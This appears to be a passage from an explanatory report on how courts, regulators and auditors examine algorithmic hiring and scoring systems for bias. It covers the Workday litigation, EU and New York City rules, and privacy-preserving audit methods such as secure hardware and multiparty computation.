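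Each new set of figures also weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten sets published at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ each give the same overall guarantee as one at 0.5, so a company can't offer both unlimited fairness figures to an auditor and strong privacy to its applicants.

### LinkedIn's measurements

LinkedIn combines several of these methods to test its own systems. One team prepares a table of members' race probabilities using BISG and the survey answers, and the product team has the model's scores and outcomes. The two teams match their records in encrypted form and see only group averages.

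Before the calculation, LinkedIn randomly changes some of the survey answers. With six racial categories and $\varepsilon = 4.5$, the chance of keeping a true answer is

$$\frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{4.5} + 5} = 94.7\%$$

The remaining 5.3% of answers change at random to one of the other five categories. An $\varepsilon$ of 4.5 is weak protection by itself, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. LinkedIn also deletes the individual estimates after each calculation and requires a minimum group size, which makes it harder to single somebody out by comparing results.

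Osoba and colleagues report two tests. In a system that ranks members, they found no significant sign that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, too low in the top six positions. In a system that recommends items to members, they compared recommendation quality across six racial groups, and the confidence intervals all overlapped. LinkedIn classified both systems as having low bias.

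Checking whether margins of error overlap is a lenient test because it can miss real differences. If one group's rate is 30% and another's is 33%, each with a margin of error of two points, the intervals overlap although the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Wrong guesses about race may also have made any real gap look smaller. The people tested probably weren't typical of LinkedIn's users. LinkedIn had to leave out members in some states because of local privacy laws, and in the second test every group's score was below 80% of the average for all users.

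Airbnb and Meta have run similar programmes in which outside organisations helped process the data. At LinkedIn, both teams work for the company, so the encryption protects members' data from the staff but does not let outsiders check that the staff tested the model members use.

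## What can courts and regulators make a company disclose?

LinkedIn tests its own systems and decides what to publish about them. When a company won't cooperate, outsiders need a court or a regulator to compel disclosure. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other during a stage called discovery, and a judge settles any disputes. Regulators can demand records without suing, but only within the powers a law gives them.

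### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main current test of what discovery can reveal about a hiring tool. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that the timing and number of rejections helped make it plausible that an algorithm had rejected him for something other than his qualifications.

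She also had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable for its customers' hiring. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains her reasoning that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others, so he could sue Workday as the employers' agent. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Others came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

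In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country who were aged 40 and over and whose applications went through Workday's AI features. At first, only Workday could say which employers had switched the features on, and it warned that identifying the people affected would be logistically difficult, as HR Dive reported. More than 15,000 people have since joined. The case also includes claims about race, disability and sex. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

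The applicants lack evidence partly because of secrecy and partly because their lawyers were slow to seek it. In January 2026, the applicants told the court they were still waiting for Workday's bias audit documents. Lin replied in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that their lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not sent a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) to any of them. They had also failed to file a brief the court had requested on customer data and bias testing.

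### Why Workday could withhold its bias tests

In April 2026, the applicants asked the court to make Workday hand over the code, data and results of its bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in the case, refused on 29 May. She accepted that the tests were relevant, but held that they were protected by attorney-client privilege, which lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyer.

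The applicants relied on *Upjohn*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1981 that the privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. They argued that data scientists had written the code and regulations had dictated what to test, so involving a lawyer could not make the work privileged. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Beeler found a 2004 case, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, more relevant. The court in that case held that raw data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse them can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking. For example, a lawyer's request for a test of applicants over 55 for sales jobs suggests where the lawyer expects trouble.

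Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, quote Beeler as relying on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data for its tests, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not sent the data to a regulator. Favro notes in *AI Governance* that Workday had also limited access to people who needed the tests to give legal advice. Reports differ on how much the ruling covers. PYMNTS says Workday must produce the historical data behind its audits, but Houston Harbaugh and Maatman et al. both report that the data used in the tests were privileged too.

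The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and only outside the lawsuit. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that Workday still tells the public it rigorously tests its products. It can do so without disclosing the results, but if it used the results in court to argue that its tools are fair, it would probably have to disclose the data behind them.

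A reasonable argument for this protection is that companies may not test at all if they fear creating evidence against themselves. But the privilege doesn't require Workday to fix anything its lawyers find. Beeler also had to rely largely on a declaration from one of Workday's lawyers about how the company had run the tests.

The ruling may also change how other companies test. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, calls it a roadmap. The firm advises clients to have lawyers choose the data from the start and to keep that testing separate from any tests they do for regulators. A company that followed the advice could look for bias thoroughly in private and do only the minimum in the tests that outsiders see. Other courts don't have to follow a magistrate judge's discovery ruling, but Lin left this one in place in June, calling it "well-reasoned".

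### Who has the applicants' records?

The applicants' experts wouldn't need Workday's tests if they had enough records to run their own. The applicants asked for these records in 2025, and Workday replied that it didn't own them and that producing them might violate privacy laws (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

The federal rules require a party to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Each employer owns its data under Workday's standard contract, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains. The applicants argued that Workday still had control because the contract lets it disclose the data when the law requires it. Beeler held that it did not, because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand and its customers could go to court to stop a disclosure.

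Lin asked for reconsideration of the separate question of whether Workday possessed the data simply because they were on its servers. In July 2026, the court found that it did not. According to Strydom, this was because Workday keeps the data in separate, password-protected customer accounts and its contracts prohibit it from freely accessing them.

These contracts protect applicants' privacy from the vendor, which most applicants presumably want. But the contracts also mean that nobody has to produce the records for all of Workday's customers together. The applicants can subpoena employers one at a time, and some employers have told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

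A first comparison of how older and younger applicants fared would need far less than the full records. For each job, an employer could count the applicants over and under 40 that the tool scored, and how many in each group got an interview. These four numbers would not reveal Workday's algorithm or anyone's résumé. They would not be enough to prove the case, because the groups might differ in their qualifications. Many employers also may not know applicants' ages, which they would need to produce the counts.

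Employers can negotiate for access that a court may not order later. CDF Labor Law advises them, before they sign a contract, to ask for rights to their own scoring data and to the results of any bias tests the vendor runs. Otherwise, an employer may have to defend its hiring without the vendor's privileged tests.

Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, including the EEO-1 reports that large US employers file each year. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so she considered the reports relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. An EEO-1 report counts employees by sex, race and type of job. It doesn't include their ages or cover the people the company rejected, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it.

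### An expert without the applicants' ages

Workday has already used the gaps in the evidence in its defence. On 10 November 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group and reject the proposed classes for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery contain no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday adds that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

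These criticisms of the applicants' case are reasonable, since the applicants have the burden of proof. But they are weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an expert without age data can't detect even a large difference between age groups.

Workday also compares employers, noting that applicants' statements to the court describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This supports Workday's point that a rejection alone doesn't show what caused it. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections have nearly all been rejected many times, whichever employers they applied to. A useful comparison would include people who got interviews and show whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where the features were on.

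Workday has failed to end the case early. In June, Lin let the claims under California law proceed, and in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She will hear arguments about the classes on 9 March 2027.

### Loomis and the secret risk score

In Mobley's case, privilege and a contract kept the evidence private. Trade secrecy was the obstacle in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, the program that ProPublica investigated, rated him a high risk on all its scales, and the judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

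Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the maker of COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighted his answers. He also objected that the program considered his sex. The court rejected the appeal, reasoning that he could check the information about himself on which the score was based and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also found that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

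Checking the inputs can catch a clerk's mistake, such as recording somebody else's conviction, but it doesn't reveal a biased formula. A rejected applicant can confirm that the résumé model has the right number of years' experience and still not know how many points it deducted for a career break.

The court did require a written warning for judges who receive COMPAS scores. The warning must mention that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. It doesn't help a judge decide how much to adjust a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court did not understand the tool. The lawyers on both sides had struggled to explain it, and the court had refused to let the company file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

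### Dun and Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court took a different approach to trade secrets in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness too low. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. When she asked for it, the agency argued that its method was a trade secret.

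The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain which of a woman's personal data it had used and how, clearly enough for her to understand the result. A company could explain how much the outcome would have changed if the personal data had been different, but handing over a complicated formula would not be enough.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person can see. The Court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

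In Loomis's case, no procedure let a judge read the COMPAS weights in private and decide whether the defendant needed to see them. How much such a procedure helps depends on the reviewer, who may need technical advice to recognise which details a rival could use.

The right also has limited value for detecting bias, because each person learns about one decision. The Austrian customer could find out that her address had lowered her score, but not whether the agency gave lower scores to women. Finding that out takes data about many people, which regulators are in a better position to demand.

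### Inspections under the EU AI Act

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias. The Act also gives public authorities the power to inspect high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can obtain the following material.

| Material | Condition for access |
|---|---|
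| Technical documentation | Relevant to the authority's task and limited to what it needs |
| Training, validation and testing datasets | The same, and where appropriate by remote access with security safeguards |
| Source code | A reasoned request, if the code is necessary to check compliance and the authority has exhausted the tests it can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient |

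This order suits a bias audit fairly well. An inspector could have found the fault in the health-care algorithm, which predicted costs instead of illness, by reading a description of its target. An inspector would have seen the shortage of young people in Rotterdam's training data. A trained model's source code is often less revealing, since it may contain only general instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. Any bias is in the weights, which these provisions don't list separately. An inspector might argue that the weights are part of the technical material the authority needs, but a company might well dispute that.

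The authorities also keep their general powers under EU product law, which include unannounced inspections and obtaining products under a false identity. An inspector could pose as an ordinary employer, which could be especially useful against a company that shows inspectors a fairer model than the one its clients use. The Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The lower figure applies to small companies.

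In return, Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only the data they strictly need, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The company therefore keeps its legal protection, as it would with an auditor who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The public may learn that a system failed an inspection but not have enough information to check the finding.

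Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation as well. If it is not enough to determine whether a system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The European Commission can request documents about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to its source code.

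Nobody has used the inspection powers to enforce the Act's requirements on hiring tools, because those requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Private companies' systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor can also usually certify its own hiring tool, so an official may never look inside one unless something prompts an inspection.

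### Researchers' access to platform data

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives people outside government access to company data. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and LinkedIn. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure.

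The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. Investigators had to buy advertisements to discover that Facebook showed mechanic jobs almost entirely to men. A university team could now request the number of men and women who saw each of thousands of existing job advertisements, and perhaps the data needed to work out why the audiences differed.

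A platform that receives a request has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, such as different data or a secure facility where researchers can analyse the records without taking copies. The regulator then decides. As in the Austrian credit case, a company that claims secrecy can discuss the form of access but doesn't make the final decision.

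The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025. Researchers have had a separate right to a platform's public data for longer, and companies have resisted it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data. Workday's screening tools are not a platform of this kind, so Article 40 would not have helped Mobley.

### New York City's published audits

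New York City requires employers to publish the results of bias audits of their hiring and promotion software, but not to reveal how the software works. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in these decisions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

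The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. It doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit would not have tested Mobley's claim of age discrimination. The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, sometimes pooled from several employers, and can leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied, although the figure might help somebody sue.

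For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, 130 men and 70 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

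Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters make their own decisions can therefore conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything, and an outsider can't easily show otherwise.

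The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. Complaints are a poor basis for enforcement anyway, since applicants who receive no notice may not know that software screened them.

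Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the penalties as up to $1,500 per violation per day. They could add up quickly, but an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to worry about them.

Trade secrecy can't explain this poor record, because a table of impact ratios reveals nothing that a rival could use to copy a tool. A better law could define the tools it covers more broadly and make employers register them, without requiring anyone to disclose model weights. Companies would also find it harder to withhold these routine audits from a court, because a company that tests to satisfy a regulator can't easily claim that it tested only to get legal advice.

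### Ideological bias in models that US agencies buy

The US government has used its position as a customer to ask about political bias. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

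The order lets vendors meet its openness requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The White House budget office turned this into instructions for agencies in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more when they need it, including details of later training and the results of bias tests. Contracts must make payment conditional on compliance with the principles, and if an agency ends a contract for non-compliance, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

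These documents could reveal a deliberate lean, such as a system prompt that tells the model to favour one party's policies. They are less likely to reveal an unintended one. When researchers trained models on WildChat, for example, some picked up another company's chatbot's habit of avoiding political positions. The system prompt of such a model wouldn't mention the habit. An agency can look for unintended leans by asking competing models the same political questions, which requires only black-box access.

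Deciding what counts as neutral is the harder problem. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, and many people would dispute that that label is neutral. Access to the weights would not settle the disagreement, and a vendor that discloses every document may still not know whether its model complies.

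## Can an auditor test a model without taking it away or seeing it?

Companies resist handing private material to a court or regulator largely because they then lose control of it. They can keep control by having the model audited where it is. The auditor may work on the company's machines under a duty of confidence, or use special hardware or cryptography that returns a result without showing either side the other's data.

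### The audit of pymetrics

In 2020, pymetrics, the company whose hiring games the Stanford researchers later studied, let a team from Northeastern University examine its software. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the arrangement:

1. The university and the company signed a contract that set five questions and listed what the auditors would leave out.
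2. Christo Wilson, who led the team, promised not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics.
3. Employees spent a day showing the auditors how they built and tested models.
4. The company put its source code and the files from seven client projects, one of them with its data, on a rented cloud computer that it had set up. The auditors did all their analysis there.
5. They ran tests that they had not described to pymetrics in advance, then watched an employee train and release a model to check that the live process matched the files.
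6. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. It said it never released a model with an impact ratio below 0.80 on this group. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They also tested what a dishonest client might do, such as submit one employee's games as those of 50 people. These tests sometimes produced a biased model, but the code flagged it every time.

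The auditors did find a gap in the safeguards that they could not have discovered by submitting test cases from outside. The software let employees release a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable.

### Why a sound test missed biased positions

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, with stated limits. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as a good example of accountable AI. But the Stanford researchers, whose records include the year of the audit, found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten.

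Both findings can be true. The Northeastern team checked whether the company tested its models as it claimed, while the Stanford team measured outcomes for real applicants. The group used to test for bias came from a general pool of players, matched for language and device type but not for the job. If applicants for an engineering job played differently from that pool, a model could pass the test and still produce a large gap.

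Wilson and colleagues said they could not directly check whether the bias group resembled real applicants. The company told them that it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the contract excluded that process from the audit. If the auditors had received selection rates for each position, they might have found the problem with much less access to the code.

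### Who pays, sets the questions and edits the report?

An auditor with generous access may still depend on the company for money. Wilson and colleagues accepted payment from pymetrics because they feared that insisting on unpaid audits would exploit graduate students and exclude people who couldn't afford to work for free. The company paid the university in full, through a research grant, before it saw the findings, so it couldn't withhold money over a bad result. A commercial auditor paid this way would still have an incentive to please a client who might hire it again.

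The choice of questions probably affected the result more than the payment did. The auditors agreed not to dispute the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. A legal reason for excluding combined groups was that pymetrics might be sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't recognise. The auditors also left out whether the games predict job performance, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. But an applicant who loses a job because of an irrelevant game has reason to complain whatever the selection rates are. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, propose an audit that starts with the assumptions behind a hiring tool, which would include such questions.

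A company can also exaggerate what an audit covered. HireVue, which sells hiring software, paid Cathy O'Neil's firm for an audit and announced that its predictions worked as advertised with regard to fairness. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the audit looked only at a test for early-career candidates, and critics accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt. HireVue replied that it had made the audit report public.

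The Northeastern auditors had fairly strong control over their findings. Only pymetrics' code, data and internal manuals were confidential, and the company could comment on drafts but not change them. The public version of Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* lacks one section, which contained proprietary details of how the company trained its models, according to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page. That page also has the contract, budget and non-compete agreement, so readers can judge the terms. OpenAI had much more control over the report on the Hugging Face break-in than pymetrics had over this one.

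Four pymetrics employees co-authored the academic paper about the audit. According to the paper, they contributed to the background and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Readers have to trust both this statement and the auditors' assumption that the company supplied genuine files.

### Scores from a platform's own algorithm

An auditor can also work through a restricted interface and never see the code. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose this for social media platforms, whose algorithms predict how likely each user is to engage with an advertisement. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to apply for data, but Imana and colleagues point out that it doesn't say how a platform should provide access safely. Their method has four steps:

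1. The auditor recruits volunteers whose sex, race or other attributes are known, and uploads their account names with a trial advertisement.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each volunteer, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
3. It counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts to provide differential privacy, and returns them.
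4. The auditor compares the groups.

The noise matters because a high score on an advertisement for disability support could reveal that a volunteer is disabled. For job advertisements, Imana and colleagues compare only people who are qualified. If $P_{a,y}$ is the share of qualified people in group $a$ who receive score $y$, the fairness gap is the largest difference between any two groups at any score:

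$$\text{fairness gap} = \max_{a,b,y} |P_{a,y} - P_{b,y}|$$

Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women volunteer, and 420 men and 300 women get the top score. If the shares of men and women differ less at every other score, the gap is 12 percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise would change each count by ten people on average, or one percentage point. Imana and colleagues calculate that, with the noise, an auditor typically needs about four times as many volunteers for the same statistical confidence, and never more than 6.34 times as many.

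This method could settle whether the algorithm or competition from other advertisers caused the unequal audiences in Global Witness's tests of Facebook, which those tests left open. The relevance scores show what the algorithm contributes before advertisers compete. An auditor would still need to examine the algorithm's inputs or training data to learn why it gives men higher scores.

Outsiders already struggle to separate these causes, and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) notes that black-box audits of advertising platforms take a lot of money and effort. It suggests that platforms might be able to make audits easier without making auditors less independent. Imana and colleagues propose that a public body vet the researchers, so that the platform would not choose its own auditor.

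The platform would still have to run its real algorithm and report the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues think the threat of punishment makes this likely, and cite the penalties Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules, but that threat didn't stop Volkswagen. The proposal also depends on who volunteers, and each new question about the same people weakens their privacy protection. No platform had adopted the method when Imana and colleagues published it.

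### Analysing the weights in place

A company can give a supervised auditor de facto white-box access, which lets the auditor analyse the model, including its activations, without being able to copy its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists several bias tests that this access would allow. For example, an auditor could erase the information about gender from a model's activations and see whether its decisions change. This resembles the midpoint edit that closed the gaps in interview rates.

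Tlaie and Farrell prefer audits on the company's premises, though they expect governments to resist foreign inspectors at leading AI laboratories. A local auditor visiting a résumé firm would face no such problem. Remote access is more convenient but gives thieves more opportunities, such as tricking an auditor into revealing a password or finding a carelessly stored one.

Tlaie and Farrell recommend a slow connection as one defence against copying the model. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At 10 kilobits per second, which is enough for tables of results, copying it would take about five months. They also recommend confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, as long as these don't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

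A promise like Wilson's limits the use an auditor can make of remembered methods, but a commercial auditor may have several competitors as clients.

### Testing a model in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment keeps the auditor and the model's owner from seeing each other's private data. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs there. The processor can also sign a record, called an attestation, of the software it loaded.

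*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to test a private model with private questions. Its protocol identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and test data, which the company doesn't see.
2. The protected area starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. It publishes an attestation that covers the software and the key.
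3. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the protected area can open them.
4. The protected area runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. It signs a record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data, and publishes the record in a public log.
6. When a customer later sends the model a question, another protected area checks the model's hash against the log before it answers. The customer receives signed evidence that the answer came from the audited model.

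The last step is meant to catch a company that passes an audit with one model and deploys another. The résumé firm would have to run both the audit and every client's applications in protected hardware. A client who received decisions without matching records would know something was wrong.

### What the hardware test costs

Schnabl and colleagues tried the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. They compressed it to four bits per weight to fit in the protected memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed version on a graphics chip, the kind of hardware companies normally use.

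| Hardware | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected area cost about 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's own figure of 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the graphics chip's, so it leaves out the cost of the protection.

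The extra time and expense are manageable for an audit. A paired test of 2,000 résumés, each 500 tokens long, would take a little over six days in the protected area at the measured speed and cost about $58, compared with less than an hour and a half and $1.20 on the graphics chip. Processing every client's applications at the slower speed would be much harder to justify. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, but models too large for one chip would still need compression.

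Compression is a problem for a bias audit because a compressed model doesn't always give the same answers as the original. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, and the original scored 58.9%. Their selection rates could differ too, but none of the three tests in the experiment measured bias between groups. The signed records can show that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the auditor would have to test the version that clients use.

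Similar methods have since reached commercial services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in protected hardware and lets customers check which model and system prompt it uses. Bicakci proposes a signed record for every AI-assisted grant decision, covering the model, the scoring rules, the prompt and the application. For a hiring tool, this kind of record would show whether an employer had changed the system prompt since the audit. Bicakci stresses that the record would not show that a decision was fair.

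### Who could break the seal?

Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the hardware. In the experiment, that company was Amazon, which also ran the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose whose signature to trust. This would make results harder to fake but leaks more likely, because breaking any one of the systems would expose the model and the test data.

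Researchers have broken such protections before. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that inferred secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, a 2024 attack that used malicious interrupts, and a 2025 attack that made different memory addresses refer to the same physical memory. Once a weakness is known, auditors can reject signatures from the affected software, but they can't retrieve a stolen model.

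The risks therefore depend on who runs the machine. If the résumé firm runs it, the firm has little reason to steal its own model, but it might want to read the test questions or forge a good score. If an outside cloud provider runs it, the firm's weights are also at risk.

Even if no one breaks the hardware's security, the test reveals the score. A dishonest auditor could write a program that hides part of the model in the score, but eight digits can hold only about 27 bits, and the compressed model has about 32 billion. Customers can still try to copy the model by asking it questions, as they can with any model offered to the public.

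### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation needs no special hardware. Each party splits its data into random-looking pieces, called shares, and the parties calculate with those. Suppose two employers use the same résumé tool, and an auditor wants to know how many women they selected in total. The first selected 37 and the second 58, but neither wants to reveal its figure.

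The employers agree to drop any thousands from their results, so that 1,037 becomes 37. To split 37, the first employer picks a random number, 612, and keeps it. It sends the second employer 425, because 612 + 425 = 1,037. The second employer splits 58 into 904 and 154 in the same way, sends the first employer 904 and keeps 154.

| | Held by the first employer | Held by the second employer |
|---|---|---|
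| Shares of 37 | 612 | 425 |
| Shares of 58 | 904 | 154 |
| Total | 516 | 579 |

Each employer adds up its column and sends the total to the auditor, who calculates 516 + 579 = 1,095 and drops the thousand to get 95, the correct sum of 37 and 58. The second employer learns nothing from the 425 it received, because the first employer would have sent the same share if it had selected 500 women and drawn 75 as its random number.

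The answer can still reveal too much. If the auditor told the first employer that the total was 95, that employer could subtract its own 37 and learn the other employer's figure. With more employers, the total would reveal less about each one. Workday's customers could use this method to add up how many older and younger applicants they had rejected, if they knew the applicants' ages.

Running a model also requires multiplication, for example of an applicant's years of experience by a weight. One solution uses three servers and splits each number into three shares, so that $x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $y = y_1 + y_2 + y_3$. The first server gets shares 1 and 2 of both numbers, the second gets shares 2 and 3, and the third gets shares 3 and 1. Multiplying out $xy$ gives nine products, and each server can calculate three of them:

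$$\begin{aligned}
\text{server 1:}&\quad x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1\\
\text{server 2:}&\quad x_2y_2 + x_2y_3 + x_3y_2\\
\text{server 3:}&\quad x_3y_3 + x_3y_1 + x_1y_3
\end{aligned}$$

The three results add up to $xy$, so they are shares of the product. The servers can use these shares in the next step without any server learning $x$, $y$ or $xy$. The servers have to exchange messages for every round of multiplications, which is one reason the method is slow.

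### PrivFair

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a tool for bias audits. The company splits its model's weights into shares, and the auditor does the same with the test data, including each person's group and correct label. The servers run the model on the test data and compute the fairness measures without seeing either the model or the data. Only the auditor receives the shares of the final rates.

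The measures need little more than addition and multiplication. Let $A_i = 1$ if person $i$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The group's selection rate and its number of false positives are

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{Y}_i A_i}{\sum_i A_i} \qquad \text{false positives} = \sum_i (1 - Y_i)\,\hat{Y}_i A_i$$

Each product is 1 for a person the auditor wants to count and 0 for anyone else, so the servers can count these people without knowing who they are.

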